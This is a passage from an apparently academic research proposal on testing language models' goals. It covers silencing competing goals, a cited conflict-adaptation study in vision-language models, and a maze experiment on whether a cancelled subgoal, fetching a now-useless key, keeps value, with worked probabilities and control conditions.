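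The rival explanation is that the model has a single goal that barely distinguishes between the options. Suppose one goal adds 1 to the value of option X and another adds 0.8 to option Y. With β at 5, the model picks X 73% of the time. Silencing the goal that favours Y raises this to 99%, and silencing the one that favours X lowers it to 2%, so the choice becomes nearly certain either way. A model with one goal that values X at 1 and Y at 0.8 would also pick X 73% of the time, but silencing that goal would make its choices more variable, because it would then choose at random.

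The experiment should have two controls. In the first, both clients want the same thing, and the instructions are as long and complicated as in the conflict condition. If the reasoning is also as long, conflict isn't the cause. In the second, the experimenter silences an equal amount of text that contains no goal.

An experimenter must also consider what the silenced part does. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, gave models that process images a version of the Stroop task with two coloured words in each picture. In one model, Hu then silenced a group of features that responded to conflict. When the second word didn't match its ink colour but the first one did, errors on the second rose from 17.5% to 59.2%. Errors changed little when the second word matched its colour. These features seem to help the model resolve conflict, so silencing them has the opposite effect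 to silencing a competing goal. Some of the new errors may also reflect general damage, since the model sometimes just repeated the word "ink".

The conflict hypothesis would fail if the variability and long reasoning remained after silencing either goal, or if silencing irrelevant text removed them just as well. It would also fail if they disappeared when one goal was silenced but not when the other was. A sceptic could still object that erasing a client's goal is the same as deleting a sentence from the instructions. To answer this objection, the experimenter should weaken the stored goal gradually and check that the model can still state it while its influence on the choice declines.

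### Proposal 3: cancel a subgoal halfway through

The last proposal applies devaluation to a step within a larger task. Besides the mazes with a useless key, Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B in mazes where the key opened a door on the way to the goal. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. An experimenter could use such a maze and, when the model is partway to the key, make the key useless by permanently opening the door and showing this on the map. Across many mazes, the experimenter would vary how many extra steps it takes to fetch the key.

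If the cancelled subgoal keeps some of its value, the model should still fetch the key when it is close and skip it when it is far away. Suppose each extra step carries a penalty of 0.05 and the key keeps a value of 0.2, equal to the penalty for four steps. With β at 10, the model would choose as follows.

| Extra steps to the key | Model that had needed the key | Identical copy that never needed it |
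|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 12% |
| 8 | 12% | 2% |

The copy in the last column starts from the same position on the same map, but with the door already open. This comparison is essential because the model may be attracted to keys anyway, which would raise the values in both columns, whereas persistence would raise only those in the first. The model that had needed the key behaves as the copy would if the key were four steps closer, so the old subgoal leads it to go up to four steps farther for the key.

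The model might also fetch the key because it hasn't registered that the door is open. The experimenter should therefore ask it about the door in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question doesn't affect its next move, and count only the runs in which it answers correctly.

The model may instead be continuing the pattern of its recent moves. To test this, an experimenter can give a third copy the same list of past moves but no sign that the door was ever locked. If it fetches the key just as often, the persistence comes from copying those moves. Moving the key after the door opens would also help, because a model still pursuing the subgoal should change its route, while one repeating its moves should keep heading towards the old place.

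The lasting-subgoal hypothesis would fail if, at every distance, the model that had needed the key fetched it no more often than the copy that had never needed it. If the first model fetched the key more often, but by the same margin at every distance, it would be persisting without taking distance into account, and a leftover value of 0.2 would be the wrong explanation. The experiment requires only observing behavior, so researchers could run it now on models whose internal activity they can't access.
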